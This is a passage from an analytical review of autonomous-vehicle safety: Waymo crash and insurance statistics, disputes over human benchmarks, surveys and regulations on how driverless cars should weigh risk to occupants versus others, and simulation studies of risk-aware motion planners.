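Waymo (2024) announced the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers overall. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) still cites these results, although Waymo had passed 200 million miles by February 2026.

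Property-damage and bodily-injury claims fell by similar amounts, so these figures show no sign that Waymo protects people by hitting more property, or the reverse. But the published percentages do not separate injuries to pedestrians from injuries to people in other cars. Claims also depend on who is liable, so if a motorcyclist runs into a Waymo car that brakes for no reason, the injury may never lead to a successful claim against the company.

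### Disputes over the benchmark

Waymo's researchers wrote the main crash papers, and the company helped with the insurance studies. But journals reviewed the crash papers and the first insurance study, anyone can download the counts, and the IIHS found almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes. The IIHS study was only partly independent because it also relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang shows that such descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, the coded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model that read only the operators' descriptions identified it as the striking vehicle in just seven of them. The IIHS researchers read the descriptions themselves, and at least two of the three had to agree.

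The choice of human benchmark makes a larger difference. These are the two sets of human injury-crash rates, per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |

Waymo multiplies the human injury crash rate by about 1.5 to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS averages over whole urban areas. This difference probably explains much of the remaining gap in San Francisco, where dense streets give way to suburbs. The two analyses also cover different years.

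Applying the IIHS pedestrian rate to Waymo's 271.3 million miles gives an expected 23 crashes instead of 93. Waymo's seven would still be a reduction of 69%, with an interval of 36% to 85%. For cyclists, the expected number falls from 65 to 14, and Waymo's nine could be anywhere from 66% fewer than expected to 26% more. The test is rough and unfavourable to Waymo, since suburbs have fewer cyclists per mile driven and the IIHS rate leaves out unreported crashes. Waymo's local benchmark is better in principle, but the benefit to pedestrians appears under both benchmarks, while the evidence for cyclists depends heavily on the adjustments.

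Under-reporting alone has a modest effect on Waymo's results. Without Waymo's correction for it, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, and the pedestrian figure from 93% to 89%. Minor crashes are a bigger problem, because operators must report bumps that most drivers would ignore. Teoh and colleagues read 736 reports from all operators and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 159 cases. These judgments are subjective, but police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they marked yes and only 16% of those they marked no. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain why the study found only 35% fewer crashes of all severities in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

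Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Both comparisons partly address this by excluding human crashes on freeways, but the results don't show how the cars would perform in snow or on unmapped country roads.

Critics also object that the average driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo answers that its comparison measures the effect on current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that beating the average does not make a fleet safe.

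Another complaint is that counting crashes regardless of fault lets other people's mistakes hide the car's own performance. The IIHS researchers thought Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of its 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Waymo includes the rest because fault is a legal question and the human benchmark includes such crashes too. Including them also keeps crashes caused by needless braking in the count. Waymo's lower rate of being rear-ended suggests that its cars do not cause more of these crashes overall, though they may still cause some.

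### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Chinese operators

Federal reports list crashes for other companies but don't include enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 50 possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, including crashes during test drives with a human supervisor. Zoox's ten crashes would match Waymo's driverless crash rate if its cars had driven 7.8 million miles, and the human rate if they had driven 2.5 million.

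California's records once allowed a limited comparison of two driverless fleets. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was significantly higher. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles, but the difference is still a reason not to extend Waymo's results to the whole industry.

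These comparisons do not include Tesla's Robotaxi service, which began after the IIHS study period ended, or fleets in China, which the American reporting order does not cover.

Even among American operators, the same entry on a federal form can mean different things. Jang found that Waymo lists no operator for a driverless trip, while Cruise listed a remote one. A researcher who searches for crashes with no operator listed between 2021 and 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. Nearly all the crash descriptions that the IIHS read were partly redacted, and operators had withheld some completely.

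### From crash totals to the planner's weights

As an example with invented figures, suppose average drivers injure 100 car occupants and 100 pedestrians over some distance. A driverless fleet with better perception and quicker reactions could cut both numbers to 10. If its planner were then changed to give more weight to occupants' safety, it would choose paths that put occupants at less risk and pedestrians at more.

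| Injured | Average drivers | Equal weights | Occupants favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 10 | 20 |

The operator of the last fleet can truthfully advertise 95% fewer injuries to occupants and 80% fewer to pedestrians, yet its cars injure twice as many pedestrians as they would with equal weights. Public statistics contain the first and last columns but not the middle one, so a fall in every category does not rule out an objective that favours one group.

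Unequal reductions don't prove such a bias either, as the airbag figures show. A company could learn more by comparing software releases that differ only in how they weigh risk. Waymo combines nearly all its driverless miles across releases, because smaller samples would make the results less certain. This is a sound way to measure the fleet's overall effect, but if an update shifted some risk from passengers to cyclists, the change would probably not be visible in the published totals.

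## Surveys, ethics codes and laws on whose risk should count

Crash totals cannot show which weights a company has chosen or, even if they were perfect, settle which it should choose. Psychologists have asked the public which weights are right, expert committees have proposed principles, and a few governments have written some of those principles into law.

### Cars for other people to buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. They recruited 1,928 people in total through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

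| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should a car sacrifice its one passenger or kill ten pedestrians? | 76% thought the sacrifice more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians at stake | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? | Median 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
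| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among several algorithms | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the respondent's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car, with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

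Most respondents thought a car should minimise deaths and were happy for other people to own such cars, but they preferred their own car to protect its passengers. This is a social dilemma because everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each person is safer still in a car that puts them first.

Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a carmaker that sells to such buyers has a reason to favour them. The incentive exists even without advertising, because owners notice delays and hard braking and complain about them, but don't notice a slightly higher risk to a cyclist. Robotaxi companies are in a different position because their passengers only buy a ride, and the company itself may have to pay when it injures a pedestrian. Cruise lost its permits after one such crash. No published evidence shows that any company has deliberately given its passengers extra weight.

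Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation, the usual answer to a social dilemma, could cause more deaths than it prevents if it puts people off buying driverless cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that driverless cars of any kind would prevent 500 of those deaths, and that cars without a bias towards passengers would prevent 10 more. If a law against the bias delayed adoption by a year, it would lead to 500 extra deaths, which would take 50 years to offset. If the bias also affected ordinary driving, and removing it prevented 100 deaths a year, it would take only five.

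The argument also holds only if the survey answers predict what people will buy, which is doubtful. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues themselves thought opinion might shift.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers conceived the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors chose whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should kill. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories between 2016 and 2018, when Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results. Each session had 13 scenarios. One was random, and the others varied the characters' number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. The site also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the car had to swerve to spare them, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

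Visitors everywhere tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also tended to spare pedestrians over passengers, though this preference was one of the weakest. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their visitors' answers. People in the cluster with many East Asian and Islamic countries cared less about sparing the young. People in the one with Latin American and some French-influenced countries cared more about sparing women and the fit. People in poorer countries were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to spare those of high status.

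These differences are a reason not to use one country's weights in another, but they are a poor basis for setting the weights. The visitors had chosen to play, so they do not represent their countries, and for its first months the site was only in English. A common preference can also be a bad rule. Few people would defend a car that drives towards the poorer of two pedestrians because voters in an unequal country prefer it.

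### Certain death and small risks

Roff's objection to the trolley problem applies to both studies, and it matters more than the limits of their samples. In their scenarios, the characters' deaths are certain, and the car has time to choose a victim but not to stop. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions that early conclusions from such surveys may not reflect the real situation. Bonnefon and colleagues concede that their scenarios contained no uncertainty, and they raise the harder question of whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the rider.

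Adding probabilities turns the wall case into a choice between risks. If hitting the wall gave the passenger a 2% chance of dying and hitting the motorcycle gave its rider a 30% chance, a car that weighted both lives equally would hit the wall. It would hit the motorcycle only if the passenger's life were weighted more than 15 times as heavily as the rider's. A survey respondent who rejects sacrificing passengers might well accept exposing them to that 2% risk.

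Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How should autonomous cars drive?*, gave 1,638 people situations in which staying in the lane or swerving could each lead to a collision, with a known or unknown likelihood. Respondents considered the probabilities when they had them, but they also regarded staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even where it did not minimise expected harm. This is in tension with research that Geisslinger and colleagues cite, in which a majority of road users preferred the lowest overall risk. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans to position a car in everyday traffic scenes. Many accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma is milder when people are not asked to accept their own death. Both surveys recorded the stated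 preferences of people who were in no danger.

Routine choices of speed and distance also distribute risk, as the overtaking example showed, so the ethical question is real even if, as some critics of dilemma surveys argue, a good car would simply brake. For example, a car might pass between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. If moving 20 centimetres to the left cuts its chance of hitting the cyclist from two in ten million to one, and raises its chance of scraping the lorry from one in ten million to three, then over 100 million such passes the move would spare 10 cyclists and add 20 scrapes. Someone has to decide whether that is a good exchange, or let training determine the car's choice. The dilemma surveys are therefore more useful as evidence of what buyers will want than as a source of numbers for a cost function.

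### Whose risk should weigh more

One view is that the vehicle should give priority to its occupants because they have entrusted their lives to it and cannot take over the driving. The company therefore owes them a duty similar to a doctor's duty to a patient. The vehicle also has more information about its occupants, including whether its seats are full and how its airbags work, while it is harder to predict which way a pedestrian will jump.

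Certainty matters, but it doesn't justify giving the passenger extra weight, because a planner with equal weights already accounts for it. Suppose one manoeuvre is sure to cut a passenger's chance of death by 10 percentage points. Another would cut a pedestrian's by 20 points, but only if she stands still, which is 40% likely, so the expected cut is 8 points. The planner already chooses the first, and a bonus for the passenger would count the same certainty twice. The remaining argument is the duty of trust, which has limits. A taxi driver owes his passenger care, but he may not run over a cyclist to spare the passenger a bruise.

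Giving everyone's risk equal weight has the simplest defence. Nearly everybody is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, and someone who didn't know which they would be today would want the rule that leaves the fewest people hurt. Equal weights also protect pedestrians more than the name suggests, because a pedestrian suffers far more harm than a car's occupants in the same collision. But a path with a low total risk can still distribute that risk badly. A path that puts 4 units of risk on a single cyclist scores better than one that puts 1 unit on each of five people, or 5 in total. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore reject relying on any single principle, and their planner adds terms for equality and for the person who could suffer the worst harm.

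Others would give priority to people outside the car, because a passenger chose the trip and benefits from it, while a pedestrian is exposed to the risk without choosing it or gaining from it. Pedestrians are also less protected in a crash, but the harm estimate already reflects that, so their lack of choice is the better reason for giving their harm extra weight.

However, this distinction doesn't cleanly separate passengers from people outside the car. A child in the back seat did not choose the trip, and the driver of an oncoming car chose the risks of the road as freely as the passenger did. Anyone who gives priority to people outside the car also has to say how much. If their deaths count three times as much as a passenger's, the car would accept a 2.9% chance of killing its passenger to remove a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian.

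The last proposal is to give less weight to the risk to people who break the rules. Traffic works because road users can rely on one another, and it seems unfair that a cyclist who keeps to her lane should bear more risk because somebody else ran a red light. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that pedestrians will step in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. Their planner therefore discounts the risk to whoever is responsible for the danger, but never to zero.

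A planner that halves the weight it gives to harm to jaywalkers would accept a 2% chance of hitting one where it would accept 1% for a law-abiding pedestrian. That added risk is a heavy penalty for a minor offence, imposed without a hearing. It would fall on children, who break rules because of their age, and on people like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. It could deter only people who knew about it, and companies do not publish their weights.

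### Which rules bind

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister issued a code of 20 rules for automated driving. The code is advisory, but in 2021 the German parliament put part of it into the Road Traffic Act, making that part binding for driverless vehicles licensed under the act. An expert group of the European Commission issued 20 recommendations in 2020, which are also advisory. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treated dilemmas as the extreme end of ordinary risk management.

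The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is binding in every member state and sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that drive on fixed routes, in defined areas or in car parks. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking and lift the limit on the number of such vehicles.

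In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government has not finalised the statement. It published a draft with ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

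The newest text is a draft UN regulation, No. 185, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved in June 2026. Countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object from the notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. A parallel text covers countries outside that system, including the United States, but it binds a country only if that country adopts it into its own law. The American delegate announced in January that her government would publish the draft for comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

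| Text | Binding in late 2026 | Property against persons | Personal characteristics | Risk to people outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics code | No | Accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury | No distinction by age, sex or constitution | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved |
| EU expert group | No | Concentrates on physical harm to people | Excluded, on Geisslinger and colleagues' reading | Correct for unequal vulnerability |
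| German Road Traffic Act | Yes | Human life comes first | No weighting when lives conflict | No separate rule in its accident-avoidance clause |
| EU regulation, 2022 text | Yes | Human life comes first | No weighting when lives conflict | Lives outside not subordinated to lives inside |
| British draft principles | No | No rule | No ban; extra care around children, older and disabled people | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group |
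| UN draft regulation | Not yet | No rule in published summaries | No rule in published summaries | No unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users |

The last row draws on summaries by lawyers, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The general standard they describe requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer must prove this with a structured argument called a safety case. That standard is sensible for most driving, but it gives little help with the cyclist and the lorry, where two careful drivers might choose different paths.

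### What a programmer could use

The ban on using personal characteristics is the easiest rule to implement, because a programmer can leave age and sex out of the cost function. But leaving them out does not guarantee equal treatment. The detectors in Li and colleagues' tests missed far more children than adults, although nobody had weighted anything by age.

"Human life comes first" is hard to turn into code because it can be read in at least two ways. Suppose a car must either wreck a parked car worth $50,000 or accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The US government values a statistical life at $11.6 million, which puts the cost of that risk at $11.60. A planner that adds up costs would therefore accept the risk and spare the parked car, while one that ranks life strictly above property would wreck it. A planner that also ranked life strictly above avoiding delay would never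 leave the kerb, since any trip carries some risk of death. The EU regulation does not specify which reading applies.

The EU rule on people outside the vehicle is the most useful of these. It requires that a life outside count for at least as much as a life inside, which excludes an ego-only planner but allows either equal weights or priority for people outside. It also seems to leave little room for discounting the lives of rule-breakers, since a discounted jaywalker would count for less than the passenger.

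Even so, the rule refers to life, so it is unclear whether a planner may put preventing a passenger's whiplash above preventing a cyclist's broken leg. It also appears in the part of the regulation on emergencies. The part on normal driving requires safe speeds, appropriate distances and anticipation of hidden pedestrians, but does not repeat the comparison between people inside and outside the vehicle, even though most transfers of risk between people happen in normal driving. The regulation's numerical limits concern other things. For example, a vehicle with standing passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², unless traffic rules provide otherwise.

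An approval authority would also need a way to detect a breach. If the system is a single network with no written weights, the authority would have to run many matched tests that vary only the person at risk, and the regulation describes no such test.

The German code's rule against sacrificing the uninvolved does not define "uninvolved" or "sacrifice". A pedestrian on the pavement is clearly uninvolved, but a cyclist also takes part in traffic and creates some risk. If "sacrifice" included any added risk, however small, a car could not drive past people at a bus stop. The code also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. One way to reconcile these provisions is to let a planner lower everyone's expected harm in advance but not pick a victim once a crash is certain. However, if the planner recalculates ten times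 a second, it is not obvious when it should switch to the rule against picking a victim.

Britain's draft comes closest to covering ordinary driving, because it refers to risk across whole groups of road users. Its weakness is that it does not specify what comparison makes a risk "disproportionate". The fleet in the earlier example, whose planner favours occupants, appears to comply when compared with average drivers, because it injures fewer people in every group than they do. But it injures more pedestrians than it would if its planner weighted all groups equally.

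The British government considered a numerical safety target but decided against including one, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. That is a fair reason not to demand proof from crash counts, but a regulator could still ask a company for the weights in its planner, or for a record of how the planner behaves in a fixed set of simulated scenes, before the first car carries a passenger.

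## Simulated planners that count other people's risk

A regulator who obtained a planner's weights would still need to know how they affect driving. Researchers have studied this in simulation by comparing planners that count only the risk to their own vehicle with planners that also count the risk to third parties. Much of this work builds on a planner that Geisslinger and colleagues described in a 2022 preprint and a February 2023 journal article.

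### How the planner sorts its candidate paths

The planner generates two-second candidate paths by varying the car's final sideways position and speed. Geisslinger (2024) reports in his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, that longer paths took more computing time without a significant improvement. A car braking at 7 m/s² from more than about 50 km/h is still moving after two seconds, so at those speeds no candidate path ends with the car stopped.

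The planner calculates the risk to each road user at every moment along a path but keeps only the highest value for each person, because the risks at successive moments are not independent. A cyclist exposed to a risk of 0.001 for an instant therefore counts the same as one exposed to it for the full two seconds.

The planner next sorts the paths into four levels, from lowest to highest: paths the car physically cannot drive, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. It scores only the paths in the highest level that isn't empty.

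When the planner checks a path against the risk limit, it combines the ego vehicle's risks from all possible collisions, but it does not combine other people's risks. If the limit is 0.01, a path with three separate risks of 0.004 to the ego vehicle fails, because they combine to about 0.012. A path that exposes three pedestrians to a risk of 0.004 each passes, because each pedestrian's risk is below the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the limit. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably greater safety.

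### From a change of speed to a harm value

The harm estimate starts with the speed-change formula applied earlier to a car hitting a cyclist. For a 1,500 kg car that hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the formula gives a speed change of 1,500 / 1,575 × 10 ≈ 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 75 / 1,575 × 10 ≈ 0.5 m/s for the car. If the same car hits a stationary 15-tonne lorry at the same speed, the car's speed changes by 9.1 m/s and the lorry's by 0.9 m/s. The formula therefore assigns most of the harm to the lighter party, whether that is the pedestrian or the car and its occupants.

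An S-shaped curve converts the change in speed into a harm value between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × speed change − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Each curve gives the probability of an injury of at least grade 3 on a standard medical scale, so property damage does not count. A death and a lifelong disability count equally, because the researchers did not want to decide which is worse.

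In the crash records, side impacts looked worse on the driver's side because someone is always sitting there, while the passenger seat is often empty. Geisslinger made the curve symmetrical to reduce this bias. Otherwise, the planner might have treated the passenger's side of another car as the better side to hit.

Another flaw is that the curve does not reach zero when the change in speed is zero. He considers this insignificant because two stationary parties do not collide. But a car that hits a pedestrian barely changes speed, so the curve assigns its occupants some harm they would probably not suffer.

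### Four principles in one sum

The risk cost combines four terms. The first, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, is the average risk to all road users. The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. The worst-off term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to make it smaller. The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who create the danger.

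risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

The preprint's formula repeats the average risk where the responsibility discount should be. As printed, the two terms cancel and total risk disappears from the cost. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, and Geisslinger's dissertation gives responsibility a separate term with its own weight.

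The preprint's definition of the discount also seems wrong. The first term divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, but the discount does not. With five road users, the first term counts a fifth of a pedestrian's risk. If the planner treats her as half responsible, the discount subtracts half of her risk, leaving −0.3 times her risk. On these two terms alone, paths that put her in more danger would score better. Geisslinger and colleagues say their design never increases a responsible person's risk without a benefit, so they presumably meant to divide the discount as well.

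The planner assigns responsibility by working out the area each road user could physically and legally reach. Someone who would have to leave that area to be in a collision bears some responsibility for the collision. Motor vehicles always bear a small share because their mass makes them dangerous. The researchers leave open how much each violation should count, and they admit that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

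Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the approach in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise their objection as being that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. The charge about context fits the worst-off term, which takes an idea that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for the basic institutions of a society and applies it to two seconds of driving.

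The principles can conflict. Geisslinger gives three invented cases, in which harm is again scored from 0 to 1. The last column adds the result of summing the first three terms with equal weights and γ = 1.

| Option A | Option B | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, no risk to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | A | B | B | B |
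| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, no risk to the other | B | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | B | B | A | A |

Geisslinger treats such conflicts as the reason for combining the principles, since each one alone can lead to a choice many people would reject. He adapted the cases from the article on the planner, so its designers knew about the problem before the criticism appeared. His argument is a reasonable defence of using several principles, and the sum avoids the second case's absurd choice of harming everyone equally. But in the third case, the sum favours the option Geisslinger uses to illustrate the weakness of the worst-off principle. Raising γ does not help, because a harm of 1.0 stays at 1.0 whatever the power. With γ = 1, the choice changes only if the worst-off weight falls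 below about 0.38 of the other two.

Equal weights also do not give the principles equal influence. In ordinary driving, collision probabilities are tiny, so a term that ignores probability would dominate the others unless γ shrank it. If someone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.0005, and a γ of 11 shrinks the worst-off term to about the same size. The same γ turns a harm of 0.9 into 0.31, which is more than 600 times as large. The worst-off term would then hardly matter for moderate injuries but would dominate for severe ones.

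Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and said that a social consensus should determine the real ones. In the dissertation, the weights come from a survey of people's preferences. The preprint also describes letting users choose as important, because countries and individuals may have different ethical priorities. If that meant letting each owner set the weights, it would bring back the social dilemma Bonnefon and colleagues described, since many owners would probably favour themselves.

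### The 2,000-scenario comparison

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic scenes, some recorded and others built by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner used the cost function above without the responsibility term. The second planner was ego-only, and the third, called standard, ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

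Planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The ego vehicle faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the ego-only planner, but vulnerable road users faced significantly less. The researchers describe this as a shift of risk to the ego vehicle that reduced the risk to vulnerable road users by more than it increased the ego vehicle's.

The simulated crashes support this less well. In the collisions that occurred, total harm to vulnerable road users was about the same under the ethical planner as under the ego-only one. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They still say that the accidents essentially confirm the risk results, which is not true for pedestrians and cyclists.

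In a later study, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) reran the ethical planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios alongside their own variant, but there was little harm to compare.

| | Original | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.7% | 78.0% | +7.3 points |
| Harm to the ego vehicle | 11.50 | 9.86 | −14% |
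| Harm to all third parties | 10.84 | 8.30 | −23% |
| Harm to vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 | +11% |

The third-party figures include vulnerable road users, whose total of 3.11 corresponds to about three certain serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios. One crash more or less could therefore change which planner looks better for them. The original planner also failed to complete almost 600 of the scenarios.

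The variant reduced total harm by 19% but increased harm to vulnerable road users. Wei and Wang suspect that the increase came from the weight on a new term for overall welfare. That term is meant to apply only when the sum of everyone's risk exceeds a reference value, but the reference value is the same sum divided by the number of risks to the ego vehicle. The sum always exceeds it when there is more than one such risk, so the term just adds the total again. Giving more weight to total risk could well reduce protection for vulnerable road users, but the study can't establish this because Wei and Wang changed the prediction network at the same time and the difference of 0.34 is less than one serious injury.

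The other road users in Geisslinger and colleagues' scenarios follow fixed paths and don't react to the ego vehicle. The researchers therefore left out the responsibility term, so the comparison doesn't test the planner's most disputed idea, which is to give less weight to people who break the rules.

### Risk from the other driver's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should also consider how well other road users can predict what its car will do. If the car is in another driver's blind spot, she may face more risk than the car calculates from its own clear view of her. Their planner estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's position and once from the other road user's. It can then minimise the first risk (egoistic), the second (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

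They say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does not account for such differences between road users. This is correct for uncertainty but not for harm. The speed-change formula gives 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car, and pedestrians have their own harm curve.

The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one exposed the ego vehicle to 7.45% to 8.71% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk. It put the ego vehicle in much more danger than the collective planner did, without consistently making others much safer.

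The T-junction results show that a planner considering only other people's risk does not necessarily give them more room. The ranges cover three assumptions about how well others can predict the ego vehicle.

| Planner at T-junctions | Average distance travelled | Average distance to the nearest road user |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 52.3 m | 4.10 m |
| Collective | 51.7–52.0 m | 4.10–4.24 m |
| Altruistic | 46.4–51.2 m | 3.61–3.96 m |

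The collective planner's total risk is low partly by design, because the total combines the same two risks that this planner minimises. The size of the trade-off is more informative. A modest increase in risk for the ego vehicle came with an equal or larger percentage reduction for each of the others, and the car travelled almost as far. These are changes in calculated risk, and the study does not report whether anyone was hurt less often in simulated crashes.

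The researchers set other people's uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They multiplied a predicted spread by a single factor, the same for everyone in a scene. Changing this factor can change what the car does. In one merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle when it assumed they could not. A real car that wrongly assumed a driver had seen it might choose the narrow gap, endangering both its occupants and that driver.

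As in the earlier study, the other vehicles did not react. The study gives no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists, although one of its illustrations shows a cyclist. The findings therefore show little about the largest differences in harm, which are between a person on foot and a car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also found that WaleNet, the neural network they used to predict movements, often produced physically impossible predictions and was overconfident, especially about the first moments. They replaced predictions that exceeded an acceleration limit with a simple model in which vehicles keep their speed and rate of turn. Geisslinger's planner gets its collision probabilities from the same network. An overconfident prediction makes the spread around a cyclist's expected path too narrow, so a planner passing close to her underestimates the risk that she will wobble into the car's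 path.

### A policy trained on the same principles

The planners above calculate a cost each time they choose a path. Li and Okhrin instead trained a reinforcement-learning policy by rewarding it for arriving and setting a limit on that cost. Their ethical version uses Geisslinger and colleagues' terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but not their term for responsibility. They trained it on 1,300 real traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others.

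| Limit on the cost | Risk to others, ego-only | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to ego, ego-only | Risk to ego, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

The ethical version put others at less risk than the ego-only version under every limit. It was also safer for the ego vehicle at the two stricter limits, which Li and Okhrin take as evidence that considerate driving protects everyone. At the loosest limit, however, the ego-only version was safer for its own occupants.

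The results vary widely between scenes. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the 75 scenes, the difference in risk to others is about 2.4 standard errors at the strictest limit, 3.8 at the middle one and 1.2 at the loosest. Chance could easily produce the last difference. This calculation leaves out differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

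Adding a risk cost of either kind produced most of the improvement. The standard policy, with only the driving rewards, put others at a risk of 0.398. The ego-only cost reduced this by 61–75%, and the ethical cost reduced it by 75–82%. A policy penalized only for risk to its own car also avoids many crashes that would hurt other people, at least when they are in vehicles heavy enough to harm that car.

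Using the same numerical limit for both versions may also have made the ethical one more cautious in general. Its cost adds up three terms, while the ego-only cost has one. Hitting a pedestrian adds a lot to the ethical cost and almost nothing to the ego-only cost. Unless the weights compensate, the ethical version reaches the limit sooner and has to drive more carefully everywhere, which would protect the ego vehicle too. Comparing the two versions at the same average speed would help show how much of the benefit comes from considering other people and how much from general caution.

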